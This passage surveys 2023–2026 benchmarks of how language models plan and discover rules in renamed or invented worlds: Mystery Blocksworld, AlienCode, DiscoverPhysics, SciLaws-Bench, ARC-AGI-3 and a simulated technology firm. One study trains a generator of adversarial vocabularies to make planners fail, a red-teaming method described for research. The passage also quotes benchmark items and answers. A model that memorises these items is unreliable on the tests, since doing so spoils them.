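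Mystery Blocksworld, part of the 2023 benchmark PlanBench, replaces the names of Blocksworld's actions and facts with unrelated words but keeps the logic the same. A planning problem renamed in this way is called an obfuscated domain. *Fluid Representations in Reasoning Models* (Kharlapenko, Stolfo and colleagues, 2026) prints a three-block problem in both the original and the renamed vocabulary, and a short word list is enough to translate between them.

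| Actions | | Facts | |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Blocksworld** | **Mystery** | **Blocksworld** | **Mystery** |
| pick up | attack | nothing on top (clear) | province |
| put down | succumb | on the table | planet |
| stack | overcome | hand empty | harmony |
| unstack | feast | holding | pain |
| | | on top of | craves |

At the start, block C is on block A, and A and B are on the table. The goal is a tower with C at the bottom, A in the middle and B on top. In the Mystery version, C craves A, blocks A and B are planet, blocks B and C are province, and there is harmony. The goal is that A craves C and B craves A. Six steps solve both versions.

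| Step | Blocksworld | Mystery Blocksworld |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Unstack C from A | Feast C from A |
| 2 | Put down C | Succumb C |
| 3 | Pick up A | Attack A |
| 4 | Stack A on C | Overcome A from C |
| 5 | Pick up B | Attack B |
| 6 | Stack B on A | Overcome B from A |

The Mystery prompt states every rule in the new words. For example, the model can attack an object only if "province" and "planet" are true of that object and "harmony" is also true. Afterwards, "pain" is true of the object and the other three facts are false. A reader who recognises this as the rule for picking up a block can translate the rest and solve the familiar problem.

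### New names and new rules

Renaming preserves every solution. If $\sigma$ is the dictionary and $a_1, \ldots, a_n$ is a plan for the ordinary problem, then $\sigma(a_1), \ldots, \sigma(a_n)$ is a plan for the renamed one. A model that solves the ordinary problem but fails the renamed one has therefore had trouble with the words.

A changed rule breaks this link. Suppose the table in the three-block problem had room for only two blocks. The plan would fail at step 2, because A and B already fill the table. No other plan works either, because the hand can only move C back and forth between A and B or put the remaining block on top of C, and neither move gets C to the bottom. The model can't find this out from a dictionary, so it has to work through the consequences of the new rule.

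Wu and colleagues point out that some of their altered tasks are closer to renaming. They rewrote logic puzzles so that the premises contradict common sense, and a model could solve these by swapping the odd word for the sensible one. GPT-4 scored 82.7% on them, down from 98.8%, a much smaller drop than in ThonPy. A model can't translate ThonPy back to Python by subtracting 1 from every number in brackets, because in some data structures those numbers are labels and not positions.

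The line between renamed and changed rules isn't perfectly sharp. A model could add 46 and 37 in base 9 by converting them to 42 and 34 in base 10, adding those to get 76, and converting the result back to 84. It can therefore use the familiar rule even here, but it has to calculate as well as translate terms.

### From collapse to parity with planning programs

New names alone made most models from 2024 and early 2025 fail most problems. Kharlapenko and colleagues tested models on 300 four-block problems. Llama 3.3 70B solved 40% in Blocksworld but 2% in the Mystery version, and GPT-4.1 fell from 92% to 18%. QwQ-32B, a model trained to reason at length before it answers, fell from 96% to 35%. It also wrote about 16,000 tokens of reasoning per Mystery problem, compared with 3,600 for an ordinary one.

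More recent models do far better on much harder problems. *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners* (Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp, 2025) used eight domains from a 2023 planning competition, with 45 new problems in each. PlanBench's Blocksworld problems have at most five blocks, whereas some of the new ones have hundreds and need plans of more than 1,000 steps. In the obfuscated version, random strings replaced the names of all actions, facts and objects. The models had no tools, and a separate program checked each plan. The table shows how many of the 360 problems each solver got right.

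| Solver | Ordinary names | Random strings |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-4.1 | 20 | 0 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 157 | 93 |
| GPT-5 | 205 | 152 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 233 | 203 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 245 | 231 |
| Scorpion Maidu (classical planner) | 234 | 234 |

Scorpion Maidu won one of the competition's tracks in 2023. It searches through possible states without using the meanings of names, so renaming doesn't affect it. Gemini 3.1 Pro, a 2026 model, beat it on the ordinary problems and nearly matched it on the renamed ones.

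Differences of about four problems within a domain in this table are probably noise. After the renaming, Gemini 3.1 Pro solved four more problems in Transport and Gemini 3 Pro solved four more in Blocksworld, but random strings presumably don't make a problem easier. Gemini 3.1 Pro used many more reasoning tokens on the renamed problems and sometimes reached its limit of 65,536, so it may have run out of tokens on a few of them before it found a plan.

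In its reasoning, Gemini 3.1 Pro often identified Blocksworld, Floortile, Sokoban and Transport from their structure alone, despite the new names. For example, it recognized a grid with things to push as Sokoban, a well-known puzzle game. It may then have recalled similar problems, so its results in these four domains are weaker evidence that it planned from the rules. It never identified Childsnack, Miconic, Rovers or Spanner. In those four domains, it solved 134 problems after the renaming, down from 141, with 4 fewer in Childsnack and 1 fewer in each of the others.

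In the four domains it recognized, Gemini also solved seven fewer problems after the renaming (97, down from 104). Recognition may still have helped it, because renaming seems to do more damage in these four famous domains. GPT-5 fell from 73 to 43 in them and DeepSeek-R1 from 50 to 12, while both lost much less in the other four. The best evidence that Gemini can plan without familiar names is therefore its result in the domains it didn't identify.

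Ignoring what names mean can also be a handicap. *EvoPlan* (Nukapotula, Moosavi and colleagues, 2026) tested problems in which the goal and the actions use different words, such as a goal that something be "heated" when the available action is "toast". A classical planner solved 44% of household tasks with such mismatches and none of the Blocksworld ones. A system in which a language model matched the words and proposed plans, and a program checked the plans, solved 98% to 100%.

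### Names that still cause failures

Other studies from 2026 found that renaming greatly reduced performance, mostly in models older or smaller than Gemini 3.1 Pro. In *When Planning Problems Become Hard for LLMs*, Debnath, Adedigba and Mallipeddi (2026) gave Qwen 2.5-72B the same 40 Blocksworld problems five times, each time replacing more of the names with meaningless ones. It solved 27 with ordinary names, 19 with half replaced and 16 with all replaced. The shortest solutions stayed the same length, so the renaming must have caused the decline. The size of the effect is uncertain because the study tested only one model on 40 problems.

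Obadinma and Zhu (2026), in *Adversarially Attacking Symbolic Vocabulary Vulnerabilities In LLM Planners*, looked for the names that would most disrupt planning. They trained a small language model to invent vocabularies and rewarded it when another model failed to plan with them, with an extra reward for names far in meaning from the originals. A solver confirmed that every renamed problem still had a solution. In Go To Object, one of their three tasks, the model steers an agent to a particular object in a four-by-four grid. In Unlock, the agent fetches a key and opens a door. The table shows how often models produced a valid plan in one attempt.

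| Task | Model | Original names | Random words | Trained names |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Go To Object | DeepSeek-R1 | 97% | 94% | 29% |
| Go To Object | o4-mini | 100% | 94% | 60% |
| Unlock | DeepSeek-R1 | 83% | 73% | 14% |
| Unlock | o4-mini | 93% | 57% | 16% |
| Blocks World | DeepSeek-R1 | 89% | 56% | 33% |
| Blocks World | o4-mini | 92% | 44% | 40% |
| Blocks World | gpt-oss-120b | 93% | 21% | 12% |

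All of these models date from 2025, so the results don't contradict those for Gemini 3.1 Pro. DeepSeek-R1 did badly on renamed problems in both studies.

On Go To Object, DeepSeek-R1 seemed to stop checking its work when given trained names it could not handle. It used self-correcting words such as "wait" about 4 times per attempt, compared with 34 times for trained names it could handle. In a failed Blocks World attempt, it considered submitting a plan "even though it may not be correct".

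Obadinma and Zhu then asked the models to work out what each name meant, and rewrote the problems using those guesses. This raised o4-mini's success rate from 60% to 98% on Go To Object, but only from 40% to 64% on Blocks World, where DeepSeek-R1's rose from 33% to 55%. An LLM judge accepted 82% of o4-mini's guesses on Go To Object but only 49% on Blocks World, which may explain its smaller gain there.

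On the grid task, o4-mini could decode the names and could plan, but often failed to do both at once. Its first score understated its ability, as GPT-4o's did in the Beth Harmon test.

However, translation also made the names easier to handle. The trained vocabularies include names such as "improvisationalfurnacehypnoticsuggests" and "improvisationalplatorimshotmajestically", which a model could easily confuse. Obadinma and Zhu checked the new names' length and their distance from the originals, but neither check measures how similar the new names are to each other. Replacing the new names with short, meaningless labels would show how much of the gain came from restoring the meanings.

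The choice of words matters even without a trained attacker. Kharlapenko and colleagues wrote 19 more vocabularies for Mystery Blocksworld, and QwQ-32B's accuracy varied widely between them. It solved 5% of the problems with gardening terms, in which "plant" means pick up and "harvest" means put down, and 48% with dark, mystical verbs such as "banish" and "entangle". Kharlapenko and colleagues suggest that words which already belong together are harder to reinterpret. That doesn't explain every result. Cooking terms also belong together, but the model solved 27% of the problems with them, and it solved only 29% with invented words, which have no existing meaning to overcome.

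QwQ-32B did best with random strings, at 65%, because it recognized Blocksworld and translated the strings directly. Corrêa and colleagues also used random strings, so Gemini 3.1 Pro's small drops in performance don't show how it would handle a vocabulary that suggests a different activity, such as gardening.

### How a model adapts to new names

Kharlapenko and colleagues also looked inside QwQ-32B to see what happens to a word like "attack" as the model reasons about a problem in which it means "pick up". At intervals during the reasoning, they recorded the model's activations for each action name and averaged them over many problems. They then subtracted the mean of all four actions:

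$$\tilde{r}_a = r_a - \frac{1}{4}\sum_{a'} r_{a'}$$

Here $r_a$ is the average activation for action $a$, and $\tilde{r}_a$ is what distinguishes that action from the others.

The action of picking up a block is called "attack" in one vocabulary and "illuminate" in another. As QwQ-32B reasoned, its representations of these two words became more alike, while those of different actions became less alike. The change levelled off after about 7,000 tokens, around the time the model usually stopped examining single actions and began to combine them into plans. The representations of the two words also came to resemble the model's representation of the same action in ordinary Blocksworld.

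A model doesn't need training in reasoning to be able to adapt. When the researchers gave QwQ-32B's reasoning to the base model it was built from, the base model's representations shifted in much the same way as QwQ-32B's. Reasoning models may have the advantage mainly because they write enough text for the shift to happen.

To test whether the adapted representations help, the researchers took them from late in the reasoning on solved problems and added them early on in new ones. At each mention of an action or fact, they blended the current activation $h$ with the adapted one $v$,

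$$h' = \tfrac{2}{3}h + \tfrac{1}{3}v$$

and rescaled the result to the original size. In the settings where the gain was statistically significant, accuracy rose by an average of 1.4 to 1.8 percentage points. The largest gain for a single vocabulary was 11 points, at the best of four layers. Averages over all the vocabularies worked better than representations from the same vocabulary, which suggests that the model had formed a concept of "pick up" that didn't depend on the word.

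These effects are small, and because the researchers tested several layers, some results near the significance threshold could be luck. In a smaller trial, deliberately mismatched representations also helped in the later layers. QwQ-32B kept reasonable accuracy when the researchers replaced its representations of all the actions with a single one, so it must also keep track of the actions in some other way. Still, matched representations did better than shuffled ones in that experiment, and subtracting the adapted representations lowered accuracy by about 3 points more than subtracting shuffled ones. The adaptation to new names therefore seems to help QwQ-32B solve the problem, but it explains only part of the model's success.

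## Discovering the rules of an alien world

In some tests, the model has to discover a world's rules by experiment, whereas a renamed planning problem gives it every rule in the prompt. Invented worlds suit tests of discovery because a program can run the rules and check the answers exactly.

### A programming language with a false manual

*ExplorationBench* (Zhang, Xiang and colleagues, 2026) presents two such worlds. AlienCode is a small programming language with 31 hidden rules to discover. AlienLogic is a system for writing formal proofs, with 24 altered rules of inference. Each model receives a manual for the ordinary version of the world, so the manual is wrong wherever the researchers changed a rule.

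One hidden rule in AlienCode affects every whole number that a programmer types. The language silently combines the number with 27 using XOR, an operation that compares two binary numbers digit by digit and gives 1 wherever they differ. The command EMIT prints a number, so EMIT(100) ought to print 100. In binary, 100 is 1100100 and 27 is 0011011, and these differ in every digit:

$$1100100 \oplus 0011011 = 1111111$$

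EMIT(100) prints 127, because 100 XOR 27 is 127 in ordinary notation. To print 100, a programmer has to write EMIT(127), because a second XOR with 27 undoes the first.

A model that sees only this output could easily conclude that the language adds 27, since 100 + 27 is also 127. To tell the two rules apart, it could try EMIT(27), which would print 54 under addition but prints 0 under XOR. Much of the skill in these tests lies in choosing experiments that separate rules in this way.

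The procedure has four steps:

1. The model reads the manual and some worked examples, which are the same for every system. AlienCode has ten programs with their true outputs, and AlienLogic has eight accepted proofs.
2. The model takes a first test before it has run anything itself.
3. It explores for four rounds, with up to 12 experiments ("probes") in each. In AlienCode, it submits a program and receives the real output. In AlienLogic, it submits a proof and learns whether the checker accepts it.
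4. After each round, the researchers copy the conversation, switch off the tools and test the copy. It lists the rules it believes hold and solves 70 held-out tasks, which the researchers kept back during exploration. They then discard the copy, so the model learns nothing from the test.

The model answers each held-out task three times, which makes 210 answers per test. If $C$ of them are right, its accuracy as a percentage is

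$$\text{Accuracy} = 100 \times \frac{C}{3 \times 70}$$

An interpreter or proof checker decides whether each answer is right, so no LLM judge affects this score.

Every system explores each world three times from the beginning. Best@3 is the highest of its three final scores, and Mean@3 is their average. Kimi K3's runs in AlienCode ended at 5.7%, about 31% and 79.0%, so its Best@3 is 79.0% and its Mean@3 is 38.7%. Best@3 shows whether a system can explore the world well at all, while Mean@3 better predicts its score on a single attempt.

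### Does exploring help?

The table shows seven of the ten systems. "Told the rules" means the researchers gave the model the complete, correct rules and let it skip the exploration.

| System | AlienCode, Best@3 | AlienCode, Mean@3 | AlienCode, told the rules | AlienLogic, Best@3 | AlienLogic, told the rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 89.0% | 73.5% | 85.2% | 79.5% | 96.7% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 88.1% | 79.5% | 69.5% | 76.7% | 95.7% |
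| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 79.0% | 39.7% | 79.5% | 59.5% | 100.0% |
| Kimi K3 | 79.0% | 38.7% | 53.8% | 74.3% | 98.1% |
| Grok 4.6 | 69.0% | 53.2% | 52.4% | 81.0% | 100.0% |
| Qwen3.8-Max | 65.7% | 64.0% | 42.4% | 77.6% | 99.5% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 12.9% | 7.3% | 39.0% | 75.2% | 97.6% |

No AlienCode run scored above 15.7% before exploring, so the best final score of 89.0% can't come from recall. Extra thinking doesn't explain it either. When Zhang, Xiang and colleagues gave the systems the same number of extra turns but no way to run programs, final scores were between 0.5% and 11.0%. Kimi K3 stated 16 rules correctly after the worked examples, but only one after four rounds of thinking without new evidence.

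Random experiments hardly helped. With a fixed sequence of randomly generated programs, the median final score was 5.7%, compared with a median of 67.4% for the systems' best runs.

The researchers also showed each system a replay of its best run, with the same programs and outputs in the same order, so that it no longer chose what to try next. Nine of the ten systems did worse in AlienCode, and the median fell to 41.2%. Zhang, Xiang and colleagues conclude that a system learns more when it designs its own experiments.

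However, this comparison favours the original runs, because each was the best of three and probably involved some luck, while the replay was a single attempt. The median of the ten Mean@3 scores is 43.0%, about the same as for the replays. Replays also vary a lot. For example, three replays of the same probes by Hy4 preview ended at 47.1%, 10.0% and 46.7%. The results show that good evidence doesn't guarantee a good score, but they are weaker evidence that choosing the experiments is what helps. In AlienLogic, replays did as well as the original runs.

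### Stating a rule and using it

In AlienCode, a model that could state every rule a task required still solved the task only 73.4% of the time. For example, Kimi K3 failed to write a function that returns the last item of a list. The command PLUCK fetches an item by position, and AlienCode counts positions from one instead of zero, so position 0 returns the last item. Kimi K3 worked this out and also knew that it had to write 27 to get 0, so it wrote PLUCK(lst, 27).

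The program crashed because AlienCode uses 53 instead of 27 for numbers inside a function. There, 27 becomes 46, and the list has no item 46. In another run, Kimi K3 wrote 53 and passed. Of the 70 held-out tasks, 69 depend on this rule about functions. In the failed run, the model had stated the rule before it explored, but left it out of its later lists of rules.

Models could also use rules that they didn't state correctly. They solved 34.6% of the tasks for which they had misstated a required rule. In its successful run, Kimi K3 reached 81.0% a full round before it listed the rule about functions. A model's own list of rules can therefore understate or overstate what it has learned.

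A model that states the rules correctly can still fail for reasons other than misapplying them. AlienCode has no command for addition, so a model has to build it from other operations, and it can know every rule and still write a faulty program. Systems that were told all the rules also had this difficulty, scoring as low as 28.6%. In AlienLogic, systems given the rules scored at least 95.7%, higher than any system scored by exploring. AlienLogic is difficult mostly because models have to find the rules, while AlienCode also requires practice in using them. This may explain why seven of the ten systems did better in their best AlienCode run than when they were given the rules.

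The same gap between knowing a fact and using it appeared when models correctly said that Mary didn't know the chips were mouldy, but then predicted her behaviour as if she did. A reminder usually helped in that test. But in AlienCode, the rules have to work together inside a program, and the systems scored between 52.9% and 92.9% even with the full list of rules after exploration.

### The same system can succeed or fail

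In AlienCode, the scores from three runs of the same system differed by up to 73.3 points. Most of this difference arose during exploration. When a system answered the same tasks repeatedly after the same exploration, its score typically varied by less than five points.

Two rules about positions in a list affect 51 of the 70 tasks, so a run that finds them early has a large advantage. GPT-5.6 Sol found both with a single probe in its first round, and its accuracy rose from 11.0% to 81.9% by the end of that round. Twelve of the 13 jumps of at least 30 points between tests came in the round when the model first correctly stated one of these rules. More exploration didn't always help, and six of the 30 AlienCode runs ended at least three points below an earlier score.

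Success in one world was also a weak predictor of success in the other. The rank correlation between the two sets of Best@3 scores was 0.35, where 1 means the same order and 0 no relationship. Gemini 3.8 Flash, for example, tied for third in AlienCode and came last in AlienLogic. Zhang, Xiang and colleagues take this as a sign that the ability to explore depends on the task. With only ten systems, the correlation is very uncertain. Eight of the AlienLogic scores lie within about seven points of one another, while runs of a single system differed by up to 20.9 points, so chance probably explains much of the order.

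### Worlds with different physics

AlienCode gives exact answers to every experiment, but physical measurements are noisy. In *DiscoverPhysics*, Wiemann, Smith and colleagues (2026) built 22 simulated worlds with unfamiliar laws of motion. In one, gravity fades much faster with distance than in the real world. In another, a steady drift pushes everything in one direction, and in a third, a force alternates between attraction and repulsion.

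The model places particles, sets their starting speeds and chooses when to measure them. The simulator returns their positions and velocities with some random error. After up to 16 rounds, the model submits an explanation in words and a Python program that predicts how particles move. Wiemann and colleagues run the program on new particles and calculate a normalized error:

$$E = \frac{\text{mean squared distance between predicted and true positions}}{\text{variance of the true positions}}$$

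An answer passes if $E$ is below 0.1 and an LLM judge, Claude Opus 4.6, gives the explanation at least 0.9 out of 1 using a rubric written by the researchers. The explanation is graded because a flexible formula can fit the motion without identifying its cause.

| Model | Average explanation score | Typical error | Worlds passed, one attempt | Worlds passed, best of five |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0.61 | 0.01 | 26.4% | 50.0% |
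| GPT-5.5 | 0.59 | 0.002 | 21.7% | 36.4% |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 0.33 | 0.1 | 4.5% | 9.1% |
| Kimi-K2.5 | 0.29 | 0.8 | 2.6% | 9.1% |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.29 | 6.7 | 0.9% | 4.5% |

Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 ran at their default reasoning settings, and both are older than the models that explored AlienCode, so these scores probably understate what current models can do.

The two strongest models consistently failed in worlds with hidden structure. In one, the 30 background particles belong to three species that look the same but exert different forces. Another has an extra dimension, so the force follows one law at short range and a different one at long range. A third contains 20 visible particles and ten invisible ones, like the dark matter that astronomers infer from the motion of stars. GPT-5.5 explained that world with an imaginary trap pulling everything towards the centre. It never proposed that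 anything was hidden, and the judge gave it a score of 0.2.

Many failures came from poorly chosen experiments. Two attempts by Claude Opus 4.7 in the world with the alternating force began similarly. In the successful one, the model noticed that the particles' speeds rose and fell, so it measured over longer intervals and found the cycle. In the other, it guessed from the early motion that the force was constant, then measured over shorter and shorter intervals, too short to show the alternation. It submitted the wrong law after using five of its 16 rounds.

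Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 both did better with their own experiments than with random ones, while the open-weight models did about equally badly with either. Claude kept improving up to 16 rounds. GPT-5.5 was ahead after two, four and eight rounds, but its explanations hardly improved after the fourth round, though its predictions kept improving. Wiemann and colleagues think it settles on one kind of law early and then only adjusts the numbers.

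The explanation score can also reject a good answer. In one world, the force comes from a "fractional" version of the equation for gravity in two dimensions. Qwen3.5 proposed an ordinary inverse-square law and predicted the new particles almost perfectly, but the judge gave it 0.5 because it hadn't recognised the fractional equation. For a fractional equation of order $\alpha$, the force is proportional to

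$$\frac{1}{r^{\,3-2\alpha}}$$

where $r$ is the distance. When $\alpha$ is ½, this is exactly an inverse-square law, with a constant of $1/2\pi$, or about 0.16. Qwen3.5 had estimated 0.16. It seems to have found the right law and lost half its marks because it described the law in simpler terms than the rubric did.

### Real laws and altered copies

An invented world may have little to do with real science. *Can LLMs Discover Scientific Laws in Real and Parallel Worlds?* (Huang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) addresses this problem with SciLaws-Bench, a set of 118 problems from published research, each with a real and a parallel version.

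In the real version, the model receives actual measurements and tries to find a formula that fits new data better than the published ones. For most error measures, the score is

$$S = 1 - \frac{m_{\text{model}}}{2\,m_{\text{published}}}$$

where each $m$ is the error of a formula and negative scores count as zero. A formula as good as the best published one scores 0.5, and a perfect one scores 1. A separate score measures whether the formula makes scientific sense. In one nuclear physics problem, for example, a model's best-fitting formula included a resonance peak that doesn't exist.

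In the parallel version, the researchers alter a published law, perhaps by adding a term for how earthquake waves weaken with distance. They build a simulator that follows the altered law with realistic noise. The model starts with no data and chooses what to measure. An LLM judge then decides how much of the altered law the model has recovered.

Huang and colleagues first checked which published laws the models already knew by giving them only the names of the variables and asking for the formula. All fourteen models recalled 11 of the laws, and no model recalled any of another 46. In the parallel worlds, models recovered the published part of the law in 92% of attempts when every model knew the law, and in 61% when none did. They recovered the complete altered law in only 12% to 13% of attempts, whether or not the original was familiar. In the world based on the Beer–Lambert law, which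 describes how materials absorb light, all fourteen models found the textbook law but missed the alteration.

Recalling the original law therefore helps a model recover the part that the researchers left unchanged, but apparently not the part they altered, so the altered part is a better test of discovery than the whole formula. GPT-6 was by far the best at finding the altered part. It recovered 42% of the complete laws, including 39% of those whose originals no model could recall.

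Models that did well on the real data generally did well in the parallel worlds, with a correlation of 0.83 between their average scores. But within GPT-6's results, success on a real problem was almost uncorrelated with success on its parallel version (0.06). The real score measures prediction, while the parallel score measures whether the formula has the right parts, so the low correlation doesn't show that skill fails to transfer between the two worlds. Using the same score in both would give a clearer answer.

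Some models found good laws but didn't submit them. On real problems, GPT-5.4-mini's best candidate scored 0.14 higher on average than its final choice, compared with 0.03 to 0.04 for GPT-6 and Claude Opus 5.5. Part of this gap is unavoidable, since the researchers identified the best candidate using data the model didn't have. Still, GPT-5.4-mini's larger gap suggests that it is worse at choosing among its own candidates.

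### Games without instructions

ARC-AGI-3, a set of puzzle games from the ARC Prize Foundation, gives the model even less information. The prompt begins "You are playing a game. Your goal is to win", but doesn't explain what winning means or what the controls do. The model sees a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells and can press a few keys or select a cell. The games contain no words, numbers or familiar symbols, so the model has to work out the goal as well as the rules.

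In *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the Foundation describes how it scores each level by the number of actions the model takes ($a$) compared with a typical successful human player ($h$):

$$S = \left(\frac{h}{a}\right)^2$$

A model that needs 100 actions where the human needed 10 scores 1%. The Foundation gives later levels more weight and limits the bonus for beating the human. Random trial and error therefore scores very low, even if it eventually works.

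The Foundation reports that humans can solve every game, by which it means that at least two of the ten people who tried each one finished it. But OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates that the average tester would score 48% on the public games.

Scores rose from under 1% to 100% in eight months.

| Date (2026) | Model | Standard setup | Adapted setup |
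|---|---|---|---|
| March | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.5% | |
| July | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% | |
| July | Claude Opus 5 | 30.2% | |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| November | GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100.0% |

The July score for Claude Opus 5 comes from The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, the September scores from ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, and the November scores from an ARC Prize statement that Zvi Mowshowitz quotes in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (2026).

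The two setups differ in what they keep from earlier moves. OpenAI found that the standard setup in July discarded the model's private reasoning after every move. The model could still see its past moves and short notes, but the setup deleted the oldest moves once the record grew too long. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and summarised old moves instead of deleting them, GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%. The adapted setup in the table works the same way.

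Memory also mattered more than how long GPT-6 Astra thought. According to TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model*, the model scored 96.7% in the adapted setup with its reasoning turned off, well above its best score in the standard setup. Since there was no private reasoning to preserve, most of the gain presumably came from how the adapted setup handled the record of the game.

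François Chollet, who created the ARC tests, accepts general settings that any customer can use, but not software built for the benchmark. This distinction seems sensible. A human player remembers what they were thinking two moves ago, so the adapted setup is closer to the conditions people played under. It also better measures what GPT-6.2 Astra can do, while the standard setup measures how well the model does with only the notes it chooses to keep.

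Scores can be misleading when a model uses software built for particular games. One such program raised Claude Opus 4.6's score from 0.0% to 97.1% on a variant of one game, but left it at 0.0% on another. The Foundation therefore keeps the games for official scores private and makes them different from the public ones.

ARC Prize also found that GPT-6 Astra wrote the rules of each game as short logical statements, invented its own shorthand for the state of the board, and used both to plan its moves. It used fewer actions than the median human on 96% of levels. Unlike in AlienCode, the model did not then have to solve new problems without the game in front of it, so the score reflects both finding the rules and using them.

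### Exploring without a persona

None of these tests needs a persona. Wiemann and colleagues tell the model that it is an expert physicist, but they don't score how well it plays one. This makes failures easier to interpret, because the model has no role that would require it to make errors or hide what it knows. A crash in a model's AlienCode program is therefore a mistake, whereas a model that gives a false account of heredity while playing Darwin may be playing him well.

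Without a persona, however, the tests don't show whether a model can discover rules without using its modern knowledge. A model can't recall the laws of an invented world, but it can still use modern methods to find them and try any force law it remembers from a physics textbook. Claude Opus 4.7 recognised the two-dimensional gravity world using a mathematical method from the 19th century. Claude's success doesn't show that it could discover gravity with only the knowledge of a scholar in 1600.

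The tests also don't show whether a model can play a character who doesn't know what the model has discovered. A game designer might want a character who has lived in AlienCode all her life and trusts the manual. After exploring, the model would know that EMIT(100) prints 127, but the character should still expect 100. A researcher could test this by asking the model to predict the output twice, once as itself and once as the character.

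## Deciding as leaders, firms and civilizations in simulated worlds

Some tests combine a persona with long-term planning. A language model plays a company's board, a head of state or an alien civilization, makes a decision, sees the result and decides again. The outcome depends on both the model's choices and the simulation's rules, so a result that seems to reflect the model's judgement may come from the rules the designers chose.

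### Running a firm for fifty years

Ghosh (2026), in *Frontier Autolab*, had language models run a technology firm from 1990 to 2040. The firm makes one major decision in each of nine eras. The first six begin between 1990 and 2020, and an LLM judge compares those decisions with what really happened. The seventh is September 2026, and the judge uses web search to check that decision against the current market. The last two, 2032 and 2040, are forecasts that can't yet be checked.

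The firm consists of sixteen personas, including a chief executive, researchers, engineers and a "Red Team" that attacks every proposal. Each era has five steps:

1. The firm receives a briefing that contains only facts from before the era began.
2. Three departments each write a memo with two proposals.
3. The Red Team criticises the proposals.
4. The chief executive decides what the company will become, what it will shut down, and which "layer" of the technology industry it will try to own, such as chips or search.
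5. The judge reveals what happened, scores the decision and adds lessons to a "Playbook", the firm's memory. It then writes the next briefing.

In the historical eras, the judge gives scores from 0 to 10 for spotting the coming technology, timing, choice of layer, willingness to reinvent the company, and avoiding hindsight. Ghosh's main measure is the "foresight–commitment gap", the score for spotting the technology minus the score for choice of layer. The gap was positive in all 24 historical eras across four runs and averaged 1.9 points. The table shows three eras from the first run.

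| Era | Idea in a memo | What the board chose | Where the money went, according to the judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1990 | Hypertext and an index across networks | A gateway for email and addresses | Operating systems, routers and internet access, then browsers and indexes |
| 1996 | Ranking search results by clicks | An exchange for business documents | Search and paid listings |
| 2014 | Deep learning on graphics chips | A content moderation service | Chips, computing power and labelled data |

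Ghosh compares this to human firms, which often see a distant opportunity but invest close to what they already do. But the set-up also makes a gap between the memos and the board's choice more likely. The departments make six proposals and the board makes one choice, so the memos have more chances to include the winner. The rules also require a first product that fewer than twenty people could build, and the firm starts with $1.5 million, so it could hardly have become a chip maker in 2014, however highly the model rated chips.

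In *Measuring and Teaching Language Model Agents to Act on Delayed Consequences* (2026), models ran a wholesale business for 90 simulated days, and a simulator determined their profit. They often diagnosed problems correctly in their notes but didn't change their purchases in time. Only three of sixteen models did better than a fixed buying rule.

### Memory and dissent

Claude Opus 5.5 played the firm in the first of Ghosh's runs, and a model called Luna 6 played it in the other three. In the fourth run, the Red Team kept its own memory of the conversation. It set numerical conditions for every project, such as stopping if fewer than 3 of 10 support managers confirmed a problem, and the board always adopted them. The firm ran manual trials for fifty years, never built a product, and received the highest average score.

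| Run | Total score (of 100) | Avoiding hindsight (of 10) | Other four scores (of 40) | Changes of identity (of 8) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 63.7 | 6.0 | 25.8 | 8 |
| 2 | 64.3 | 5.2 | 27.0 | 8 |
| 3 | 62.3 | 5.2 | 26.0 | 8 |
| 4 | 66.0 | 7.3 | 25.7 | 3 |

The totals here are twice the sum of the five scores, averaged over the historical eras. The judge used different rules for its own totals in different runs. Subtracting the hindsight score puts the firm that never built anything narrowly last. The scoring rewarded caution, because a firm that makes no bold claims about the future can't reveal much knowledge of it.

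Ghosh argues that the content of the Playbook also shaped the firms. In the first three runs, the Playbook mostly held lessons about technology, markets and buyers, and the firm took on a new identity in every era. In the fourth, it held only lessons about how to test an idea, and the firm changed identity three times. This comparison can't separate the effect of the Playbook from that of the Red Team, because the fourth run differed in both. Ghosh has specified versions without a Playbook and without a Red Team but has not run them. The rules also required the firm to justify keeping its old business, which partly caused the changes of identity.

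The four runs aren't independent either. The later runs probably had access to the first run's files, and the second run reused the first run's company names for four eras.

### Two more routes for temporal leakage

Scores in the historical eras rose by 1.4 to 2.6 points per era, which is consistent with the firm learning from its Playbook. But the score for avoiding hindsight tended to fall as the total rose, with a correlation of −0.58 within runs. The rise may instead reflect the models' better recall of recent technology than of the early 1990s. The tests with prompted dates showed that instructing a model to ignore later events often fails, and Ghosh identifies two other ways later knowledge can affect the results.

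One way hindsight can enter a briefing is through the choice of facts. A briefing uses only facts on record before its era begins, so every fact in it passes a date check. But an author who knows what happened during the era can still choose facts with that in mind. In the fourth run, the 1990 briefing highlighted a 1989 proposal for a hypertext system at CERN, the physics laboratory near Geneva. That proposal became the World Wide Web, and an author who didn't know this might well have left it out.

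The other is a judge that labels foresight after the fact. The judge reads six proposals, already knowing which technology won, and can credit the firm for whichever proposal mentioned it. If another technology had won, a different proposal might have looked prophetic. The same model also played both the firm and the judge in each run.

People also leak knowledge of later events into these simulations. During a service outage in the first run, the human operator wrote the board's decision for January 2020. In it, the operator told the firm to watch for a public model that worked from prompts alone and was at least ten times larger than Megatron, a large language model of the time. That describes GPT-3, which came out five months later.

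### National leaders in a crisis

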